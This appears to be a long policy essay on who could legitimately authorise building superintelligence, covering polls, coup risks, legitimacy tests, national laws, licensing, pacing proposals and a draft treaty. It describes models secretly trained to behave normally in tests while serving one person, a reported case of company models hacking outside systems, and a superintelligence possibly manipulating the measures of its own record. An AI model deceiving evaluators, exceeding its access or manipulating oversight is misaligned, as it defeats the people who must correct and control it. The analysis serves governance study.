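The 64% combines the first two rows. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the separate figures and discloses that the institute donates to the site's publisher. Only about a third of Americans chose to wait for safety, and nearly as many wanted nobody to ever build superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also says people want to wait for scientific agreement, but the answer, as reported, mentioned only confirmation, not who would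 provide it.

The 5% is even more misleading. Those people wanted development "as quickly as possible", which the institute equates with the status quo. But people who chose "normal business processes" may well have been thinking of what companies do now. If so, support for the status quo was about 16%. Hardin quotes Max Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but Tegmark was counting everyone who chose "normal business processes" or was unsure as an opponent of a race.

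Even on the less dramatic reading, people who wanted to wait or never build superintelligence outnumbered supporters by four to one. This view was more common among people who knew more about what AI can already do. When Bryson Gillette tested respondents on this, 72% of high scorers wanted to wait or never build, compared with 49% of low scorers.

Some answers suggest that people had not thought the matter through. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both.

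### What newer polls add

American opinion was still cautious in 2026, but poll results depended heavily on the choices pollsters offered. In September, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. That support is more than twice the share who chose "never" in the 2025 poll. Opinion may have hardened, but the new poll also asked for a single yes or no on both measures, so people could not support the pause and reject the ban.

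When polls offer a middle option, many people choose it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These questions concerned AI in general, so a respondent could want ordinary AI to slow down and superintelligence to stop.

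Bryson Gillette polled Americans about superintelligence again in late September, surveying 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control. The earlier poll, which found 64% opposed, asked a different question and covered all adults, so the difference doesn't show that opposition fell. The 58% figure also doesn't show what voters would think of a government project.

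Very high support for a precaution doesn't show that people would permit the technology if the precaution were taken. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but most of them might still oppose building a superintelligence that had one.

These polls are good evidence that strong public buy-in does not exist in the United States, but they don't measure opinion in countries like India or Nigeria, whose people would face the same risk.

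### How a public could say yes

A poll is better evidence of refusal than of permission. Someone who answers a few questions hasn't agreed to a particular project and may not know what it involves. To give convincing permission, people would need a specific proposal, time to examine it, and a vote that the builders had promised to respect.

Ireland has used a procedure with most of these features. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly selected citizens spent five weekends hearing evidence about the country's constitutional restriction on abortion and recommended changing it. Parliament then put a change to a referendum, and 66% of voters approved it in 2018. A citizens' assembly on superintelligence could question the builders, read the dissenting report on their safety case and publish its own conclusions before anyone voted. It would still represent only one country, and its members would have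 to rely on experts who disagree.

A public can also refuse a technology after companies have paid for it. In November 1978, Austrians voted 50.5% to 49.5% against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. A vote on superintelligence would need to come before training, because a model, unlike an unused power station, can cause damage while it is being trained.

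A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the Statement doubted that any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. Most inventions probably haven't, and that would be a strong objection to applying the conditions to every invention. But a society can withdraw a dangerous car or chemical after the first accidents, and it might not be able to withdraw a superintelligence.

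A good sales campaign could also produce buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo recalled hearing colleagues at OpenAI say "We need to sell the public on AGI" so that people would let them build it. Companies are entitled to argue for their plans, but a company that used a highly persuasive AI to win the vote would be using the technology in question to get permission for it. An assembly would need independent advisers, and any rules for a vote would have to restrict such campaigning.

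### Why a closed project suits someone seizing power

The four conditions don't require the builders to serve anyone but themselves. A would-be dictator could build a superintelligence deliberately, at a guarded site, with expert staff and careful precautions against accidents. The precautions would even help, because few people would have access, outsiders would know little about the work, and the security staff would already be in place.

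In *AI-enabled coups*, an April 2025 Forethought report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try, and could succeed even in an established democracy.

A coup normally needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, so it can fail if enough of them refuse. Part of the danger is that AI systems that obey only one leader could do these jobs instead, which would remove that obstacle.

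The loyalty could also be secret. A developer might train a model to behave normally in tests while serving one person's interests, and that model might pass the loyalty on to successors it helped train. A few insiders could gain a similar advantage without hidden training if they had sole access to a system with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several stakeholders. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, strengthen oversight of the leading projects, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

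Sharing a system makes it harder to protect from theft, because anyone with access to the model's weights could steal them. But outsiders can have a say over a system without having a copy of it. They could inspect the training records, use the model through a restricted interface and take part in decisions about its use.

Any one of several people should then be able to halt the system, but nobody should be able to direct it alone. Suppose each of five keyholders has an independent 5% chance of being willing to abuse the system. If any of them could use it alone, the chance that at least one would be willing to abuse it is 23%. If three had to agree, the chance that at least three would be willing is about 0.1%. This protection disappears if one leader chooses all five keyholders.

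A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, suggested that leaders who claimed to be preventing a coup might install their own allies to supervise AI laboratories, so that any coup would at least favour their side. The people who give permission to build superintelligence should therefore come from institutions that don't answer to the same person, such as a court, an opposition party and a foreign partner.

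Many Americans share the concern about power. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 65% thought the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, and 66% thought the same of possible human extinction. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing harm on their own, while 33% were more worried about the agents.

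Prohibition could concentrate power too. Dean Ball objected to the 2025 Statement partly because he thought stopping superintelligence would take a global organisation with practically unchecked power. Another participant in the debate replied that countries already ban unsafe technologies without creating such an organisation. An inspectorate that could only refuse permission would also have much less power than the owner of a working superintelligence, although it would still need checks.

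A project that met all four conditions but answered to one person could still be a catastrophe for everyone else. This danger of a coup doesn't refute the claim, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The claim does need a further condition, that no individual or small group can direct the system alone. Meeting it will make the site harder to keep secret.

### Authority over people, and by a machine

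So far, the people giving permission and the people receiving it have had roughly equal minds. In an April 2026 paper, Rost argues that nearly all theories of legitimate government assume "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity in how the governors and the governed think. This similarity lets citizens follow a minister's reasons, judge the results and object when something looks wrong.

The paper considers what happens to legitimacy when a superintelligence holds authority under favourable conditions. The system is far more capable than any human institution at the relevant work, and a constitution limits it to a defined role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. National and local governments keep every power they haven't expressly given it. People can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it, and they must renew its authority at regular intervals. Rost also assumes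 the system at least tries to do its job.

Rost then applies six tests and requires an arrangement to pass all of them:

| Test | What it requires | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can assess the reasons for its decisions | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Structural failure that better design might fix |
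| Resilience | Society can cope if it breaks down | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Accountability | It answers for its actions and faces penalties | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Failure that technical progress might fix |

The verdict on legitimacy depends on whether a superintelligence would be opaque or incomprehensible. People could follow an opaque system's reasoning if they had better tools, but no human could follow an incomprehensible system's reasoning, even with full access. Rost expects a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't. If it turned out to be only opaque, interpretability research could in principle solve the problem.

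Rost's most useful observation is that safeguards which normally work separately could fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still ask it tough questions and replace its leaders. With a superintelligence, explanation, questioning and penalties would all depend on people being able to judge its work. Three checks that share a weakness protect people little better than one, just as developers who all make the same mistake can't correct one another.

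To the objection that tests designed for human governments were bound to fail a superhuman one, Rost replies that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, while secret sentencing software does badly on legitimacy. This is a reasonable defence of the tests, but it doesn't show that all six are essential. Someone who cared only about results could accept a ruler nobody understood if it had a good record. Rost takes this view seriously but points out that people would still need an independent way to judge the record, and a superintelligence might be able to influence the measures they used. The paper also considers only a single system, and several systems that checked one another might do better.

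The analysis also implies that builders can't make up for a missing vote by promising to hold one after a superintelligence exists. Before then, people are judging other people and can still question their reasons, compare their predictions with the results and refuse. Afterwards, the regular renewals in Rost's arrangement could become formalities, because voters would be deciding about something they couldn't evaluate, perhaps with its own advice.

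### Who answers for the decision

The person who gives permission should also answer for the consequences. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned against giving AI agents legal personhood or rights and said that the humans who develop them must clearly bear responsibility for what they do, according to AFP's *ローマ教皇、AIに法的人格や権利を与えるべきではないと主張「機械は人間ではない」* (2026). InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported that he also wanted decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force to remain under human oversight.

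Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, explains that making an AI system a legal person could help its maker avoid liability, even though it can sound like a way to hold the system accountable. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the harm it caused, and the victim would get nothing if the car had no assets. The developer of a superintelligence could use the same defence, and the harm could be far greater.

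Keeping the developers liable stops them from escaping responsibility that way, but it can't compensate anyone after a catastrophe that leaves no working courts. Responsibility has to begin earlier, with named people who approve the training run and can explain what gave them the authority to do so. *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the pope's speech, in which he rejected the excuse that nobody really chooses. He said that AI's future "is not pre-determined" and that people have a responsibility to reject some of its applications when necessary.

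The Pope called identifying international institutions that can put ethical principles for AI into practice the "most urgent" challenge, according to Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). He did not say who should make the choice about superintelligence. No international institution can yet authorise or forbid a frontier training run.

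## National law, voluntary accords and a single national project

A national government can control the training runs on its own territory without waiting for an international institution. It can inspect data centres and fine their owners or take them to court. The companies with the strongest public models are all American, so for now the choices of the US government and a few American states matter most.

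A change in official American terminology has made rules about superintelligence harder to write. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A federal document about super intelligence may therefore concern an ordinary chatbot, so a law about machines that outperform the best humans would need its own definition.

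### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips the others use.

Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should have four layers of control and audit. The innermost layer is the company's own controls, which monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from entering computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes an independent assessment. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes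 sure the company acts on them.

Large companies organise their financial auditing in much the same way, and this arrangement sometimes fails. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in December 2001, had an outside auditor and a board audit committee chaired by an accounting professor. The auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron the year before, roughly half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect auditors and requiring chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, with prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The accord has no comparable provisions and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

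*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, internal checks had already failed at one signatory, where managers were free to ignore them.

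The accord could help make development controlled and informed, because an outside auditor may find a fault the builders missed. But it doesn't require anyone to make a decision before a training run starts, and it doesn't cover companies that didn't sign, including all the Chinese developers.

The US government has since put some pressure behind it. In early October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The task force intends to consult groups ranging from consumers and religious organisations to AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

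The task force began work in mid-October with a 120-day time limit and told AI laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). So the accord's outside audit now has a deadline, and officials will ask about it. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline, since the accord has no legal force.

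In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require companies to work with the government and others. Self-regulation could plausibly handle everyday security problems, which companies want to fix anyway, but it is less likely to make a company stop training, because stopping could cost it billions of dollars and let competitors get ahead.

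### Laws that require disclosure and audits

Several laws already turn some of these promises into duties. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act has applied to the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine them began a year later. These are the main terms for three of the four:

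| Law | Main threshold | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; the fullest duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
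| European Union, AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks and how it decides whether to use a model internally. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risk from internal use. The law also protects employees who report a serious danger. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state to require such audits.

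California can fine a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but it can't reject the framework for being too weak, and the developer doesn't need the state's permission to train a model. If a company's framework lets it train a dangerous model whenever its chief executive considers the risk acceptable, and the chief executive approves one, the company has followed its framework and the state can't stop the training run. This also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because it could be fined for breaking any specific commitment it makes.

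American legislators have considered stronger requirements. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to meet certain conditions before training a model, including being able to shut it down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was removed in negotiations with the governor.

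The thresholds are another weakness. Jared Kaplan says some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold at that level, like California's, can miss important models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover far more models. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which they generally know before training begins. They must then evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks to society and protect it against theft.

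The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but this power only covers models that companies offer in Europe. If a company trained a superintelligence in Texas and used it only for its own research there, the Act would mostly not apply, even though such a model could be the most dangerous kind.

A fine of $1 million is unlikely to change a major decision, since Anthropic's existing financial commitments come due at about $1 million every eight minutes. The European penalty is more serious and could be about $800 million for OpenAI at its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but that is still less than half of what the company loses in two weeks. A company that thought it was about to build a superintelligence might pay the fine rather than comply.

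These laws are therefore best at informing outsiders, though a company that has to report its accidents also has some reason to avoid them. But an annual audit may come too late if a developer trains several generations of models between audits.

### Licensing a training run

Under a licensing law, a developer would need a regulator's approval before training a sufficiently powerful model. The usual comparison is with nuclear power. For most American reactors, the company first applied for a construction permit and submitted a preliminary safety analysis. The regulator's engineers reviewed the application, a separate committee of experts gave its own opinion, and the public could take part in hearings. After construction, the company needed an operating licence, based on a final analysis of the plant as built. Operators then loaded the fuel and tested the reactor at low power before increasing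 the power in stages. Resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work at every plant.

A regulator could treat a training run much the same way. Before the run, the developer would submit its safety case and state the computing power and training methods it planned to use, the abilities it expected the model to gain, and who could halt the run. The regulator's staff would test the safety case and the site's barriers, and an independent panel would look for mistakes. A licence might then allow the run up to a fixed amount of computing, with no internet connection and compulsory stops for testing. If a test showed that the model was much stronger than the developer had predicted, the licence would lapse until somebody explained why. The developer would need further approval to let its staff use the model, and again to release it.

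In principle, licensing meets more of the claim's conditions than disclosure does. Someone who owns no shares in the company has to make a deliberate decision before each training run. The regulator can set the conditions for control and refuse a developer that knows too little. Because training without a licence would be illegal, the law would also restrain careless companies within the country, which are the least likely to sign an accord.

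The comparison with nuclear licensing is weakest on the evidence a developer can give a regulator, because AI developers can't calculate how a new model will behave the way engineers can for a reactor. A regulator could refuse every application to build a superintelligence, which would make licensing a ban in practice, or it could gradually come to accept weak arguments because rejecting them would stop a large industry.

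Speed is also a problem. The company behind two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for its licences in March 2008 and received them in February 2012. Reviewing each new frontier model that slowly would stop most of the work, though some people would consider four years reasonable for a superintelligence. It is also harder to define what needs a licence. A reactor is one machine on one site, but an AI developer runs many reinforcement learning jobs at once and often continues training an existing model. The law would probably have to license a whole site and the total computing it uses, because otherwise companies could split a large run into several small ones.

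A regulator also needs some distance from the industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies, partly because critics thought the commission put promotion ahead of regulation. The same conflict could easily arise in a government that sees AI as a source of national power.

No American law requires permission to train a frontier model, but Congress had three serious proposals before it by December 2026. Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would give the government power to block dangerous models. Under the MONITOR Act,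 a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

Requiring approval before release is a large step, but it comes late for superintelligence, because the company's staff might already have been using the model for months. China also leaves a gap. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public, but its rules deal mostly with what the chatbots tell people.

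A weak federal law could also leave developers with fewer duties than they have now if it replaced state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against what the White House describes as the costs of complying with varying state laws (*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A September 2026 Senate draft would override state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

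### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, which fall somewhere between disclosure and full licensing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
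2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

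The most important difference between Amodei's plan and the laws already in force is that the government could block training. Under the accord or SB 53, the developer decides whether to start a training run. Under Amodei's plan, a developer could still start one without a licence, but the government could stop it. Officials would have to notice the danger in time, so the plan also needs risk assessments and people inside the company.

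Amodei suggests enforcing the speed limit through a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after a developer trained a significantly stronger model, it could not use that model to improve future ones, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research by some factor, and better models double that factor every *d* days. A developer that has to wait *w* days is always using the help it could have had *w* days earlier, so the factor shrinks to

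2^(−w/d)

of what it would have been. If the factor doubles every 180 days, a 90-day wait reduces it by 29%. If it doubles every 30 days, the same wait reduces it by 88%. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest, as a speed limit should. (The calculation leaves out a further effect, which is that slower research also delays the next doubling.)

Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day version, which by the same formula would reduce the factor by 5% in the slower case and 28% in the faster one. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, the company still allows safety and security work with the new model during those 14 days. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety and security, and paused general releases of new frontier models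 until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei calls these steps experiments, which leaves Anthropic free to drop them.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and uses its model of how AI research might speed up. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime.

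These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. They also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count. Legislators could close this gap by counting the total improvement since the last model that went through the full wait.

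Lifland supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would also let the government block models. Amodei wants officials to use that power through a well-defined process, not arbitrarily or in secret. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of assessing AI risk is so undeveloped, but would still rather have a government make them than the companies. They disagree more about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks that learning to align a superintelligence will take many years, far longer than any American lead over China, and that a domestic law therefore can't be enough.

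They also disagree about how to pace the industry. As Parekh describes it, Amodei's fifth principle sets capability thresholds, and the government would block any model that crosses one without matching gains in safety and security. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety case, though a cap wouldn't show which models are dangerous.

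Other critics doubt that a developer should design the rules at all. In a September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The November plan answers much of the objection about penalties, since it would let the government stop a company's work. Amodei now also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could put the public at risk.

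On 18 November, before the five principles appeared, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work, and warned that politicians would choose a bad mechanism if nobody developed a good one. A waiting period measured in days is specific enough to write into a bill, but the capability thresholds are not yet specific enough, because developers and evaluators still disagree about whether current models have crossed existing thresholds.

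Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the law. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agrees with both points. Any such law will be hard to pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto AI regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more optimistic, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

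### A single national project

A government could instead take over the work and allow nobody else to do it. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended racing to artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether the government should start one.

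The US government might be able to create a single national project without nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and require companies to accept national defence contracts. The government could reserve so many AI chips for its own project that frontier training would be impossible elsewhere. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

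Hastings-Woodhouse developed seven safety features with the help of semi-structured interviews of experts in AI safety and governance.

| Safety feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Technical staff report dangerous capabilities quickly and have protected ways to dissent |
| Pause protocols | Staff or leaders can call an emergency halt, and each new stage requires a safety case |
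| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal authority from Congress approve or refuse major steps, such as training a new model |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors examine how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists follow rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights or an internal power grab |
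| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with a possible treaty |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in AI research and requires more oversight as research speeds up |

Interviews like these are good for collecting ideas and spotting omissions, but they can't show whether a pause protocol would survive an order from the president. Hastings-Woodhouse also bases some features on existing practice. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI's policy called for new tests after every doubling, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. If effective compute grew tenfold, OpenAI's rule would trigger three rounds of tests and the others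 one each.

American intelligence agencies have used a system for urgent warnings since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. OpenAI's slow response to its September alert showed that an AI project would need a similar system.

The best argument for centralising is that it leaves fewer builders. Suppose five American and five foreign groups could each build a superintelligence, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that doing so is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65%. Merging the American groups into one project with the same 10% chance leaves six groups and lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead to 47%. The project would also have no investors to satisfy, and it could use the combined lead of the American companies for safety work. RAND's analysis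 supports centralising on security grounds, since stopping the most capable states from stealing a model probably requires help from national security agencies.

But the foreign groups would react to a secret American project. If it frightened them into hurrying, and their chance of a wrong decision rose from 10% to 17%, the total would return to almost 65% and the merger would not have reduced the risk. A project whose official purpose is to win a race seems quite likely to have this effect. Its own chance of error might rise too, because political leaders can put as much pressure on scientists as shareholders do.

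Secrecy may also protect less than its supporters hope. The Manhattan Project had military guards and isolated sites, yet Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy. Gathering the best models and researchers in one place would give thieves a single, very valuable target.

A government is also poorly placed to regulate itself. The agencies that ran American nuclear weapons factories largely policed their own safety for decades, and civilian regulators did not license the factories. In 1989 the FBI raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, on suspicion of environmental crimes. The contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. A national AI project could hide its mistakes in the same way, and outside evaluators who can now publish at least some of what they learn might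 have to keep all of it secret.

Centralising would also give whoever controls the project the means to seize power, so its board's authority matters. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to make the board's decisions binding, so that the project's leaders can't overrule it. The president might still choose its members or replace members who refuse to go along. A board with some members from the opposition and the courts would be harder to control, though a president in a hurry would have little reason to accept one.

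The table compares the arrangements as they would work if people followed the rules.

| Arrangement | Deliberate | Controlled | Informed | Thoughtful | "Only" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No decision required before training | Company controls with an outside audit | Auditors report to directors | Independent board committee, but no penalties | Six signatories |
| State disclosure and audit laws | No permission needed | Companies must follow their own frameworks | Published frameworks and incident reports | Protection for whistleblowers, small fines | Mostly large developers |
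| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission, not permission | Duties to reduce risks and prevent theft | Compulsory evaluations | Large fines | Models offered in Europe |
| Licensing of training | Approval before each run | Conditions and inspections | Regulator reviews a safety case | Final decision lies outside the company | Everyone in the country |
| Amodei's five principles | Government can block a run; wait before self-improvement | Mandatory testing | Embedded evaluators | Rivals face the same limits | Frontier companies in the country |
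| Single national project | Board approves each run | Potentially the strongest security | Internal auditors, little outside scrutiny | No investors, but political pressure | One domestic builder; foreign rivals remain |

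## International agreements and a joint international project

Even a strict licensing law in the United States or China would not bind developers in the other country. National rules alone therefore can't ensure that superintelligence is built only deliberately and under controlled conditions. They may not last long on their own either, because legislators who see another country pulling ahead have a reason to relax them.

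One country would gain little time by stopping alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

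Governments could agree to prohibit superintelligence for now, build it together, or threaten to sabotage anyone who tries to build it alone.

### A treaty that defers superintelligence

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. They drafted a fifteen-article treaty to show what the prohibition in the 2025 Statement might look like in practice. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI had that ability, so the treaty would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

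| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, apart from authorised exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The ban would start at 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded that limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

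To enforce these limits, governments would have to control the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility open to inspectors. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a group small enough to stay unregistered would be too slow for a practical prohibited run.

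Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is easier because the industry is unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them. Taiwan could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

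Owners could keep running existing models on registered chips. Inspectors would use cameras, measure power and rerun some of the declared work to check that owners weren't also training new models. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

Limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve, so the treaty would restrict research too. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in neighbouring fields and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers,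 few enough that overseeing them is at least conceivable. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

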